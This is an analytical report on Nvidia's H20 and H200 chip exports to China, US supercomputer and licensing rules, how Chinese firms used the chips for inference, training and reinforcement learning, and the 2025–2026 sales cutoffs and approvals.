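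The rule also applies whatever the supercomputer is used for, so a large site that only runs a chatbot could break it. If ByteDance's traffic in March 2025 had the same mix of prompts and answers as DeepSeek's, handling it would have required roughly 138,000 H20s. If ByteDance had divided that work among fewer than 50 sites, at least one of them would have had more than 2,703 chips.

It is debatable whether such a site is a single "system". A note to the definition describes a typical supercomputer as having thousands of closely coupled processing cores working in parallel. Servers that answer separate requests do not need to be closely coupled, and each of Ant Group's copies of R1 uses only 32 chips. If BIS counted each copy as a separate system, even a very large inference site might be legal, and IFP's argument would apply mainly to training clusters.

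A cluster at IFP's limit of 2,703 H20s would be small for training. It would have the same arithmetic speed as about 400 H100s. At 35 percent utilization, it could perform 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, about a third of what training a model like DeepSeek-V3 requires. A cluster several times that size would still be far smaller than those used to train frontier models.

### Comparing the order with Colossus

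IFP described the order as more than six times the size of xAI's 200,000-chip Colossus. That is correct as a count of chips, but Colossus used H100s, as IFP's own note points out. The comparison looks very different in H100-equivalents:

**H100-equivalents = number of H20s × 148 ÷ 989**

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines the unit by 8-bit speed, but the result for the H20 is the same.

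| Group of chips | H20s | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's supercomputer limit | 2,703 | 400 | 0.2% |
| Limit with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 4,545 | 680 | 0.3% |
| Equivalent of DeepSeek-V3's training cluster | 13,700 | 2,050 | 1% |
| One third of the chips delivered | 127,000 | 19,000 | 9% |
| All chips delivered | 380,000 | 57,000 | 28% |
| One third of the chips ordered | 444,000 | 67,000 | 33% |
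| All chips ordered | 1.33 million | 200,000 | 100% |

The chips would not all have been in one place. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent compete with one another, and no public report suggests that they planned to pool their chips. If the three had split all the deliveries equally, each would have had less than a tenth of Colossus's capacity.

But a company can train an important model on a cluster smaller than Colossus. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 in under two months on 2,048 H800s, which together have the same arithmetic speed as about 13,700 H20s. If the three companies had split the deliveries equally, each would have had enough H20s for nine clusters of that speed. Any of them could then have trained a model of V3's size while using most of its new H20s to serve customers.

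### The evidence from Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

IFP also argued that Tencent had probably broken the rule already, by training Hunyuan-Large on H20s. That model, released in November 2024, has 389 billion parameters, 52 billion of them active for each token. IFP stated as fact in its summary that Tencent had H20s in a training facility, but said in the body of the article only that Tencent "may have used" them for Hunyuan-Large.

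The evidence comes from instructions that Tencent published with the model's code. In a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Tencent reports testing the training scripts on H20s. It says that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a relatively small amount of data, takes at least 32 chips to adjust all the parameters or at least eight to adjust a small set of added ones. Tencent also says that running the 16-bit version takes 16 H800s or H20s.

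None of this shows which chips Tencent used for the original training, which takes far more computing power than fine-tuning. Tencent's *Hunyuan Large*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, does not name any training hardware either.

Gupta and colleagues wrote that Tencent "explicitly states" it trained the model on H20s, but the instructions don't go that far. They also examined the code, which uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a direct connection between chips that Nvidia reserves for its data-center products. These features rule out consumer chips and older Nvidia chips. But as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, the code alone doesn't show which of Nvidia's recent data-center chips Tencent used, so it could have used A100s or H800s.

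IFP linked to Gupta's copy of Tencent's code and noted that the instructions covered only fine-tuning. The two works therefore rely largely on the same evidence. Tencent also had other chips to choose from, as Gupta and colleagues report that the company used A100s in experiments for an image model it released in May 2024.

Suppose, however, that Tencent did train Hunyuan-Large entirely on H20s. IFP put the training at 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations and calculated that it would have taken four to nine months on fewer than 2,700 chips. The formula for training gives similar results:

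| H20s | Days at 40 percent utilization | Days at 90 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 2,703 | 253 | 113 |
| 4,545 | 151 | 67 |
| 11,400 | 60 | 27 |

IFP considered the longer times more realistic, and Somala gives 30 to 50 percent as the usual utilization in training. IFP's note on the calculation gives 67 to 151 days, but the article gives four to nine months. The note's figures are exactly the times for 4,545 chips, so IFP seems to have used the ordinary 32-bit speed for the note and the TF32 speed for the article.

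The difference matters because Tencent had little time. Nvidia began shipping H20s in February 2024, about nine months before Tencent released the model. A 253-day training run would have left only a few weeks to install the chips and to fine-tune and test the model. If the legal limit was 2,703 chips, Tencent almost certainly needed more. If it was 4,545, Tencent could have finished training in five months while staying within it.

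IFP instead compared Hunyuan-Large with DeepSeek-V3, a model of similar size that took less than two months to train. To train Hunyuan-Large that quickly at 40 percent utilization, Tencent would have needed about 11,400 H20s. That would have been well over the limit, but only about 1 percent of the million H20s that Nvidia is thought to have shipped in 2024. Hunyuan-Large is at best evidence that Tencent could train a large model on H20s, and the other 99 percent of the chips may have been used for other purposes.

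### Inference as part of building a model

The H20 is much better suited to inference than to training, which critics can cite against IFP's argument. But developers also use inference to build better models, so a company that buys H20s may not want them to serve customers. IFP and Somala both made this second point in spring 2025.

The clearest example is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong describe how they taught a 32-billion-parameter model to solve math problems this way. Each round has four steps:

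1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 512 problems, or 8,192 answers in all.
2. A program compares each answer with the known solution and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right or −1 if it is wrong.
3. The program calculates how each answer did relative to the other 15 answers to the same problem.
4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

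The calculation in step 3 is:

**advantage = (reward − average reward for that problem) ÷ standard deviation of those rewards**

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. Right answers get a larger adjustment because they are rarer.

If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Yu and colleagues discard these problems and have the model answer more problems until they collect 512 useful ones. This improves training but requires even more inference. After training, the model correctly answered 50 percent of the problems in a 2024 American math competition, up from almost none.

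Writing the answers is ordinary inference, and it can take a long time. Each answer can be up to 20,480 tokens long, so one round could produce as many as 168 million. A thousand such rounds would produce 168 billion, about as many answer tokens as DeepSeek's whole service generated in a day in February 2025. Most answers are shorter, but Yu and colleagues note that a few very long ones usually determine how long this stage takes. While those finish, each chip handles only a few answers at a time, and the H20 can be faster than the H100 under those conditions.

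### Reinforcement learning on H20s

Developers did use H20s for reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues do not name their chips, but they used verl, a software library from ByteDance's cloud unit, and verl's documentation gives the hardware for several runs. verl's *Recipe* (2025) lists three attempts to reproduce the DAPO results. An early version of the method reached 44 percent on the math competition using 128 H20s, while the complete method reached 52 percent using 128 H800s. The H20 run left out two of the method's four main techniques, which probably explains its lower score better than the chip does.

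Larger models have also run on H20s. verl's *Training DeepSeek 671b* gives a setup for reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3 with 512 H20s, and another for a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with 128. In both, the H20s generate the answers and update the parameters. Even the larger setup uses less than a fifth as many chips as IFP's supercomputer limit and has the arithmetic speed of only about 77 H100s.

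A company that also owns faster chips can split training work between those chips and its H20s. *StreamRL* (2025) describes an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model in which 32 H20s generated the answers in one data center while H800s updated the parameters in another. This produced 23 to 31 percent more output for the same hardware cost than using only the H800 data center. The sites had to exchange data only when the H800s sent new parameters, which took less than 2 percent of each round's time even with a 72-billion-parameter model.

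*RollArt* (2025) describes the same division of labor as typical, with H800s for training and H20s for generating text. H20s could therefore speed up the development of new models by freeing a company's H800s for training, even if the H20s never updated a parameter. Chinese companies had bought many H800s before the October 2023 rules, so measuring the H20 orders in H100-equivalents may understate how much they added to training capacity.

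This way of developing models does not require one very large site, though. The H20s can be in a different data center from the H800s, and the published setups used between 32 and 512 H20s. Companies may have run much larger projects without publishing details, but those H20s would be hard to tell apart from others that served customers.

Developers also use inference to produce synthetic data, which is text generated by one model to train another. Tencent reports that it trained Hunyuan-Large partly on such data. Somala describes a cycle in which a reasoning model generates good examples and developers use them to train a better base model, which they then turn into a better reasoning model. He also expected that AI systems would do research themselves and that a country with more inference capacity could run more of them at once.

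Supporters of a ban disagreed about whether H20s would mainly help China build better models. In *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge*, Hausenloy (2025) argued that the chips threatened American competitiveness chiefly because they would let China run existing models for far more users, and that they would "not necessarily" help it develop more advanced ones.

### How developers divide their computing power

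Spending is a rough guide to how much computing power goes into building models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference for customers, so research and development accounted for about 60 percent of the total. Epoch AI based the figures on The Information's reporting of the company's projections near the end of the year, and calculated the inference cost from Anthropic's revenue and gross margin.

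Research and development includes much more than the training run that produces a finished model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they went public in January 2026. Much of their R&D computing went into experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. Some of this work is inference, which an H20 does well, and some is small training runs that do not need a very large cluster.

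If the buyers had divided the 380,000 H20s they received the way Anthropic divided its spending, about 230,000 would have gone to research and development. Those chips would have had the arithmetic speed of about 34,000 H100s. Less than half of them would have gone to final training runs, so those runs would have had the equivalent of fewer than 17,000 H100s, spread across several rival companies.

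These are probably overestimates, because Anthropic mainly builds and sells AI models, while the Chinese buyers also have large consumer and cloud businesses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, even counting the inference they did for customers. The Chinese buyers could still have used tens of thousands of H20s for research. That would have been enough to improve their models considerably, even if none of them built a cluster close to the size of Colossus.

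## The April 2025 license requirement and what the cutoff showed

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export H20s to China, which stopped the exports. Chinese companies had to manage with the chips they already had for the next three months, so that period is a rough test of why they had ordered more.

The timing was surprising because Feng and Allyn reported the same day that the White House had put its planned H20 limits on hold. Two sources told them officials had worked on the limits for months and could have imposed them that week. The White House changed course after Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. One source attributed the change to Nvidia's promise to invest in American AI data centers. The sources may have described a decision that the White House then reversed, or they may not have known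 about the notice.

On April 14, the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future", according to Nvidia's April 15 securities filing, which TipRanks (2025) reproduces. Until the filing, major Chinese cloud companies expected H20 deliveries by the end of the year, and Nvidia's own sales team in China seemed unaware of the notice, according to a Reuters article republished by The Financial Express, a Bangladeshi newspaper. The government also allowed no grace period for selling existing stock, as Nvidia complained in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

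### How BIS can restrict one company

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a single company to get a license for certain exports without publishing a rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter. BIS's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) explains that each letter specifies the items covered, how BIS will review license applications and how to submit them. A letter binds only the company that receives it, but ignoring one carries the same administrative and criminal penalties as violating any other license requirement.

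The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also act quickly. Its *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (2025) allow it to notify a company orally about exports that might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and confirm the notice in writing within two working days.

One company may receive one of these letters while its rival does not, according to a lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). In this case, BIS also restricted AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. AMD disclosed that the new requirement applied to its MI308 chip and could cost it up to $800 million, according to TipRanks' *AMD says U.S. export control may result in up to $800M* (2025). The law firm Miller & Chevalier concluded in its *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025) that BIS appeared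 to have sent letters to both companies.

A license requirement still allows sales that BIS approves, but the supercomputer rule generally directs BIS to presume that it will deny applications for buyers headquartered in China. The letters may have set a different policy for the H20 and MI308. Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended in July.

### A limit on bandwidth instead of arithmetic

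The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or both. It applied to exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered in those countries or owned by parent companies there.

The October 2023 thresholds, by contrast, depended on arithmetic speed and chip area. The table compares the two tests, with interconnect bandwidth given as the speed of links within a server.

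| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Links (GB per second) | License under 2023 thresholds? | License under the H20 bandwidth test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 900 | Yes | Yes, because of its links |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.35 | Slower than the H100's | Yes | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 | No | Yes |
| Hypothetical H20 with half the arithmetic speed | 1,184 | 4.0 | 900 | No | Yes |

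The bandwidth test does not cover the H800, which is much better than the H20 for training, so it could supplement the 2023 thresholds but not replace them. But it prevents Nvidia from escaping the controls by disabling still more arithmetic hardware. To stay below the test's limit, Nvidia would have to slow the memory and links, and slower memory would make the chip worse at generating answers.

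Nvidia began another redesign anyway. Huang told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent about it in Beijing in mid-April, and the first samples were expected as early as June, according to TechNode's *Nvidia may launch new export-compliant AI chip samples in June* (2025). But Nvidia told customers that all its future reduced-performance chips for China would need US approval.

### What the government gave as its reason

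According to Nvidia's filing, the government said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". A chip is diverted when it ends up with a user, or in a use, that the seller did not expect. The government did not accuse any Chinese company of having built an illegal supercomputer with H20s, or Nvidia of having broken the law.

In a note added to its April 15 article, IFP wrote that the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule, as IFP had argued. This describes a warning about risk as a finding of a violation. The notice came six days before the article, so the article cannot have prompted it, but IFP had recommended a limit on memory bandwidth to the White House in March.

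The wording may also reflect the law more than the government's view of the orders. The supercomputer rule allows BIS to notify a company of an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" certain end uses, and Nvidia's filing contains almost the same phrase. Those end uses include supercomputers and advanced chip production, but not running a chatbot for millions of people. If BIS relied on this rule, it had to cite a listed use, even if its main worry was that H20s would help China serve more users.

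The choice of bandwidth suggests that inference may have been part of that worry, since memory bandwidth is the H20's main advantage in running models. But fast memory and links also help in a supercomputer, as Reuters noted in the article republished by Fidelity, so the notice is poor evidence for either use.

### What the cutoff could reveal

If Chinese companies needed the H20s immediately to serve users, the cutoff should have led to rationing, higher prices and delayed services. If they had stockpiled chips, their services should have run normally at first. If they wanted the chips for one large training project, that project should have stalled.

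The cutoff lasted about fourteen weeks. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, Nvidia announced on July 14 that it would resume applying for H20 licenses after the White House assured the company that it would receive them.

That may have been too short for a shortage to develop. Suppose ByteDance received a third of the 380,000 H20s delivered in the weeks before the cutoff, or about 127,000. At Ant Group's speeds and with DeepSeek's mix of prompts and answers, ByteDance would have needed about 188,000 more H20s to handle its growth in traffic between March and September, or 31,000 a month. The new chips would have covered about four months of growth, until August. At half those speeds, they would have lasted only until June. A few months without signs of a shortage would therefore fit commercial use almost as well as stockpiling.

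Investors did not expect much immediate harm to Tencent. Its shares fell 1.8 percent on April 16, while Hong Kong's Hang Seng index fell about 1.9 percent (Lim 2025, *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*). Alibaba's shares fell 4.1 percent. Tencent's smaller drop slightly favors the view that it had chips in reserve, but one day's share prices also reflect much other news, including the trade war.

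### Tencent's stockpile

Tencent's management discussed its chip supply five weeks after the cutoff, in Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Its president, Martin Lau, said the company had "a pretty strong stockpile of chips" and described how it would use them:

- Advertising and content recommendations came first because they earned money immediately. Tencent said AI had raised the share of people who clicked on some ads toward 3 percent, from about 1 percent for ordinary ads in a feed.
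- Training language models came next. Lau expected Tencent's existing high-end chips to be enough for "a few more generations" of models.
- Inference needed the most chips, especially as reasoning models and AI agents used more tokens. Tencent planned to meet this need partly with more efficient software and smaller models.
- Renting chips to cloud customers had a lower priority while supplies were short.

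Management also said that user demand had not yet exceeded what Tencent's chips could handle. This is fairly strong evidence that Tencent had bought ahead of its needs, and it counts against the idea that it urgently needed every H20 it had ordered to run its own services. But Lau did not give the number of chips or say how many were H20s, and he had good reason to reassure investors that the new controls would not hurt the company.

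Buying ahead of need does not show that Tencent feared a ban. Guan and Ding (2025), in *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite U.S. Chip Curbs*, wrote that Tencent had stockpiled the chips in response to US controls, but Lau said only that it had acquired them "previously". Nikkei Asia, in *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for "generations"*, also wrote that the three large buyers had stockpiled billions of dollars' worth of H20s in advance.

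Tencent's spending suggests that much of the stockpile predated the surge in orders. Its capital spending was 27.5 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025, almost twice as much as a year earlier but about 25% less than in the last three months of 2024. If Tencent had received and paid for a year's supply of H20s during the surge, its spending would probably have risen from the previous quarter. The comparison is rough because the totals also include items such as land, and a company may pay for chips before or after they arrive.

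Lau's remarks give little support to the idea of a concentrated training effort. He said training required higher-end chips, Tencent had got very good results with a smaller cluster, and further training of finished models did not necessarily need very large clusters. That would make the H20 an odd choice for Tencent's largest training runs. But Tencent could no longer buy the chips for a larger cluster, so Lau had an obvious reason to tell investors it did not need one.

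### Shortages at cloud providers

Cloud customers had more trouble. Tencent said in May that a limited supply of chips was holding back its AI cloud revenue. In late June, The Information reported that H20s had become scarce in China, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage*. Cloud providers said that Chinese alternatives could not match Nvidia's chips. Techzine, summarizing the same report, wrote that most organizations using DeepSeek's R1 ran it on H20s in the cloud, and that the shortage was already limiting how Chinese companies could use the model.

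This is moderately good evidence for commercial use, because customers wanted to run models and could not get enough capacity. Such a shortage would be unexpected so soon after the cutoff if the chips had been bought purely to stockpile. But it does not show that China had too few H20s overall. The country had about 1.5 million of them, while all its reported token use at the end of June would have required about 326,000, or perhaps twice that with slower software. Tencent's priorities suggest that customers who rented chips went short because companies that owned them could keep them for their own use.

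The April cutoff also cannot have caused the whole shortage. H3C reportedly warned about H20 supplies in March, and Reuters reported before the cutoff that an H20 seller was getting higher prices. In May 2026, Tencent was still saying that its cloud business had long lacked chips and that it had held back from renting out capacity to protect its own supply, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion*.

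Buyers still wanted H20s when sales were due to resume in July. Nvidia told Chinese customers that it would at first struggle to meet demand, according to *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs*, even though it reportedly had at least 600,000 unsold H20s. That demand is only slight evidence of commercial use, because a company that had just seen Washington stop sales without warning would also have had a strong reason to rebuild its stockpile.

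### DeepSeek's delayed R2 model

If Chinese companies were buying H20s to train models, a training project should have stalled after the cutoff, and DeepSeek's R2 did. DeepSeek had planned to release R2, the successor to R1, in May 2025. In late June it still had no release date because its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with the model's performance, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek's R2 AI Model Could Create Too Much Demand for Nvidia Chips* (2025). Reuters was summarizing a report by The Information, which cited two people with knowledge of the matter.

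News outlets drew different conclusions from The Information's article. Reuters emphasized that a shortage of H20s could limit the use of R2 after its release. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek’s newest model delayed by GPU export restrictions* (2025) said that DeepSeek had too few chips to improve the model. Techzine went further, saying that R1's users had taken up so many H20s that no capacity remained to train R2. Tom's Hardware's *AI disruptor DeepSeek's next-gen model delayed by Nvidia GPU export restrictions* said it was unclear whether DeepSeek had already finished R2's initial training.

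A shortage of chips for running R2 would support the commercial-use explanation, while a shortage of chips for training it would support the training explanation. Even a shortage for training R2 would not show that the large H20 orders were for training, because the reported buyers were mainly ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and none of these reports says that those companies had ordered chips for R2.

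H20s were also probably a small part of DeepSeek's training capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek used 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s for R1. If that is right, H20s made up 60 percent of the chips but only about 18 percent of their combined arithmetic speed. They could still have been useful for generating answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek could still do substantial development work, since in late May it released an R1 update that, according to The Decoder, brought the model back in line with top models from OpenAI and Google.

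In August, Reuters' sources gave another reason for the delay. Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to develop R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the company ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train the model on them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The article says the authorities intervened after the H20 ban. That timing is hard to reconcile with a plan to release R2 in May, unless DeepSeek had started training on other chips or the official pressure began earlier.

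Huawei's chips could make up for the missing H20s in training, but only in theory. A US official estimated in June that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). If all of them were Ascend 910Cs, they would match the combined arithmetic speed of about a million H20s, roughly the number Chinese companies had ordered but not received. For inference, IFP put the 910C at about 60 percent of the H100's speed and the H20 at 120 percent. At those speeds, Huawei's entire output would replace only about 100,000 H20s.

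The cutoff should therefore have done more lasting damage to inference than to training, if developers could get Huawei's chips to work reliably. DeepSeek's reported failure suggests they could not yet do that for a frontier model. If that report is right, R2 stalled mainly because training on Huawei's chips was difficult, so its delay is only weak evidence that anyone had ordered the H20s for a large training run.

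## Sales reopened, then refused: July 2025 to November 2026

Washington ended the cutoff too soon for it to reveal much about why Chinese companies had ordered so many H20s. On July 14, 2025, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to license the chip again. This gave buyers hope of getting the roughly one million chips they had ordered in the spring and never received, but little of that business came back. Over the next sixteen months, Beijing did as much as Washington to decide which Nvidia chips entered China, so sales in this period are a poor measure of what Chinese companies wanted.

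### Washington changes its mind

Bloomberg's *Nvidia, AMD to Resume AI Chip Sales to China in US Reversal* (2025) described the decision as a dramatic reversal that could add billions of dollars to Nvidia's revenue that year. AMD received a similar assurance for its chips.

Relations with China had changed by July, although the H20 was still as useful in a supercomputer as it had been in April, when the government cited the risk of such use as its reason for requiring a license. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to resume H20 sales in China*, the two countries had negotiated a preliminary trade deal a month earlier. China resumed exports of rare earth metals, and the United States lifted its controls on chip-design software. S&P Global dates the lifting of the software controls to July 2, less than two weeks before Nvidia's announcement. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also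 been traveling between Washington and Beijing to argue for the sales.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the H20 became part of a wider trade bargain. Some members of Congress objected and asked President Trump to reconsider.

Digital Pakistan reports that the Commerce Department began issuing H20 export licenses on August 8, and Nvidia's annual report also dates the first ones to August. They came too late for the quarter that ended in July, in which Nvidia sold no H20s to China.

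### Why the H20 orders did not come back

Demand looked strong that summer. Although Nvidia reportedly had 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, worth about $7 billion to $8 billion at $12,000 each, it ordered another 300,000 from TSMC. But Huang later said Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-center chips had fallen from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

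Huang blamed US restrictions. Those restrictions explain the lost sales between April and August 2025, but not why sales were so low after Washington began issuing licenses.

Pressure from Chinese officials was part of the reason. In September 2025, China's internet regulator pressed companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, Bloomberg Government reported. Nvidia had cut down this card, made for powerful desktop computers, to comply with US rules. Washington allowed the sale, so the obstacle in this case was Beijing. A company that had wanted H20s in March could reasonably conclude that buying any Nvidia chip had become politically risky.

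Buyers had their own reasons for showing little interest in the RTX Pro 6000D. They hoped Washington would soon allow more powerful chips, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, says instead that the card cost too much for its performance. Both articles draw on the same Reuters report, and the two reasons are compatible, since a chip looks more expensive when a better one may be coming.

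Hope for a better chip gives buyers a reason to delay, which is the opposite of the effect of fearing a ban. The H200, which Washington later allowed, shows how much a buyer could gain by waiting.

The H200's price has to be estimated. Figures in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) imply that a server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan ($300,000) in mainland China in late 2025. If the rest of the server added 38 percent to the cost of the chips, as it does for the H100, each H200 cost about $27,000. That estimate may be too high, because the H200 was still banned then and sellers could charge extra.

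| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip (estimate) | $12,000 | $27,000 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (TFLOPS) | 148 | 989 |
| Cost of 1,000 TFLOPS | $81,000 | $27,000 |

A company buying chips for training would save $54,000 per 1,000 TFLOPS by waiting for the H200. Even a one-in-three chance of that saving is worth about $18,000, which could justify waiting some months. A company buying chips to serve chatbot users would gain less, because the H20 and H200 differ much less in memory bandwidth than in computing power.

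The collapse in purchases adds little to the evidence for stockpiling. Orders fell even as AI use kept growing, as they should have if companies had stockpiled H20s in early 2025. But official pressure and the hope of better chips would have produced the same drop.

### The terms for the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to approved customers in China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) links the decision to a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and to months of lobbying by Huang. The H200 is more than six times as fast at training as the H20, which the government had blocked eight months earlier.

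A rule of January 13, 2026 put the decision into practice. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips one by one. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes three things an applicant has to demonstrate:

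- The exports will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to US customers.
- The Chinese buyer has procedures for complying with export rules, including screening its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product's performance and security.

Trump also wrote on social media that 25 percent of the money from the sales would go to the United States (Roll Call, 2026). The government collects this share as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them into the United States, where they incur the tariff before going on to China. The tariff on a $27,000 chip would be $6,750.

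Opponents wanted to deny Chinese developers computing power and preserve the American lead in AI. Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market would harm the US technology industry, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The opponents had wide support in Congress. A week after the new rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance a bill requiring licenses for exports of certain AI chips.

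Sales were slow to start. On February 24, a Commerce Department official told the same committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May, Reuters reported that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had licenses by mid-July, but deliveries were still negligible.

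### From 3.4 million chips requested to a few tens of thousands delivered

The size of the licenses became public only on November 19, 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee published export records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, according to The Washington Post, cited in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), which leaves about 300,000 for AMD.

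The records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they do not confirm any deliveries. Together with news reports, they show roughly how many chips got through each stage.

| Stage | Chips | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for US licenses, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million (Nvidia and AMD) | Companies |
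| US approvals, same period | 879,000, of which about 580,000 Nvidia | Washington |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | Nvidia and its customers |
| H200s Beijing was reportedly ready to admit | Fewer than 200,000 | Beijing |
| H200s that reached large internet companies by November | About 10,000 each for several firms | Beijing |

The 3.4 million figure is an uncertain measure of demand. Nvidia and AMD, or two distributors, may have applied to supply the same customer, in which case the total counts the same demand twice. Companies also had reason to ask for more than they needed, because a license is useful even if it is never fully used.

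Washington approved about a quarter of the chips requested. The committee named four of the buyers, all of which are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to China's military.

| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 |

Together the four companies account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the approvals. ByteDance is not among them, so these figures do not show which company had the largest allowance.

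Tencent's figure also seems to conflict with *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), which reports that the US allows each company up to 100,000 H200s. The two figures would agree if at least 50,000 of Tencent's chips were AMD's, or if the limit applied per license rather than per buyer.

### The chips in Hong Kong

Beijing stopped most of the H200s at the border. About 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, two people told Reuters, because China had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. The first deliveries had reached ByteDance and Tencent by August, under import licenses that Chinese officials granted case by case. One person said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Three people described further small shipments through intermediaries.

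Ten thousand H200s are still enough to be useful for training. Together they have the same arithmetic speed as about 67,000 H20s. In 90 days at 35 percent utilization, they could perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about eight times as many as it takes to train a model like DeepSeek-V3.

Nvidia's reported sales are more consistent with these small deliveries than with the stock in Hong Kong. In the quarter ended October 25, the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-center chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips, enough for eight companies to receive 10,000 each. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at that price.

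Earlier sales cannot easily explain the difference because deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned the stored chips, so Nvidia may not have recorded them as sales to China. The estimate of 600,000, which comes from two unnamed people, may also be too high. The sales figure is more reliable because it comes from a listed company's accounts.

It is also unclear whether the stored chips were only awaiting shipment. Reuters described them that way, but James reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Companies could in principle run the chips where they were stored, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* notes that Hong Kong lacks the electrical power. If an H200 draws 700 watts, as an H100 does, 600,000 of them would need 420 megawatts, not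 counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

On the mainland, meanwhile, a seller was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

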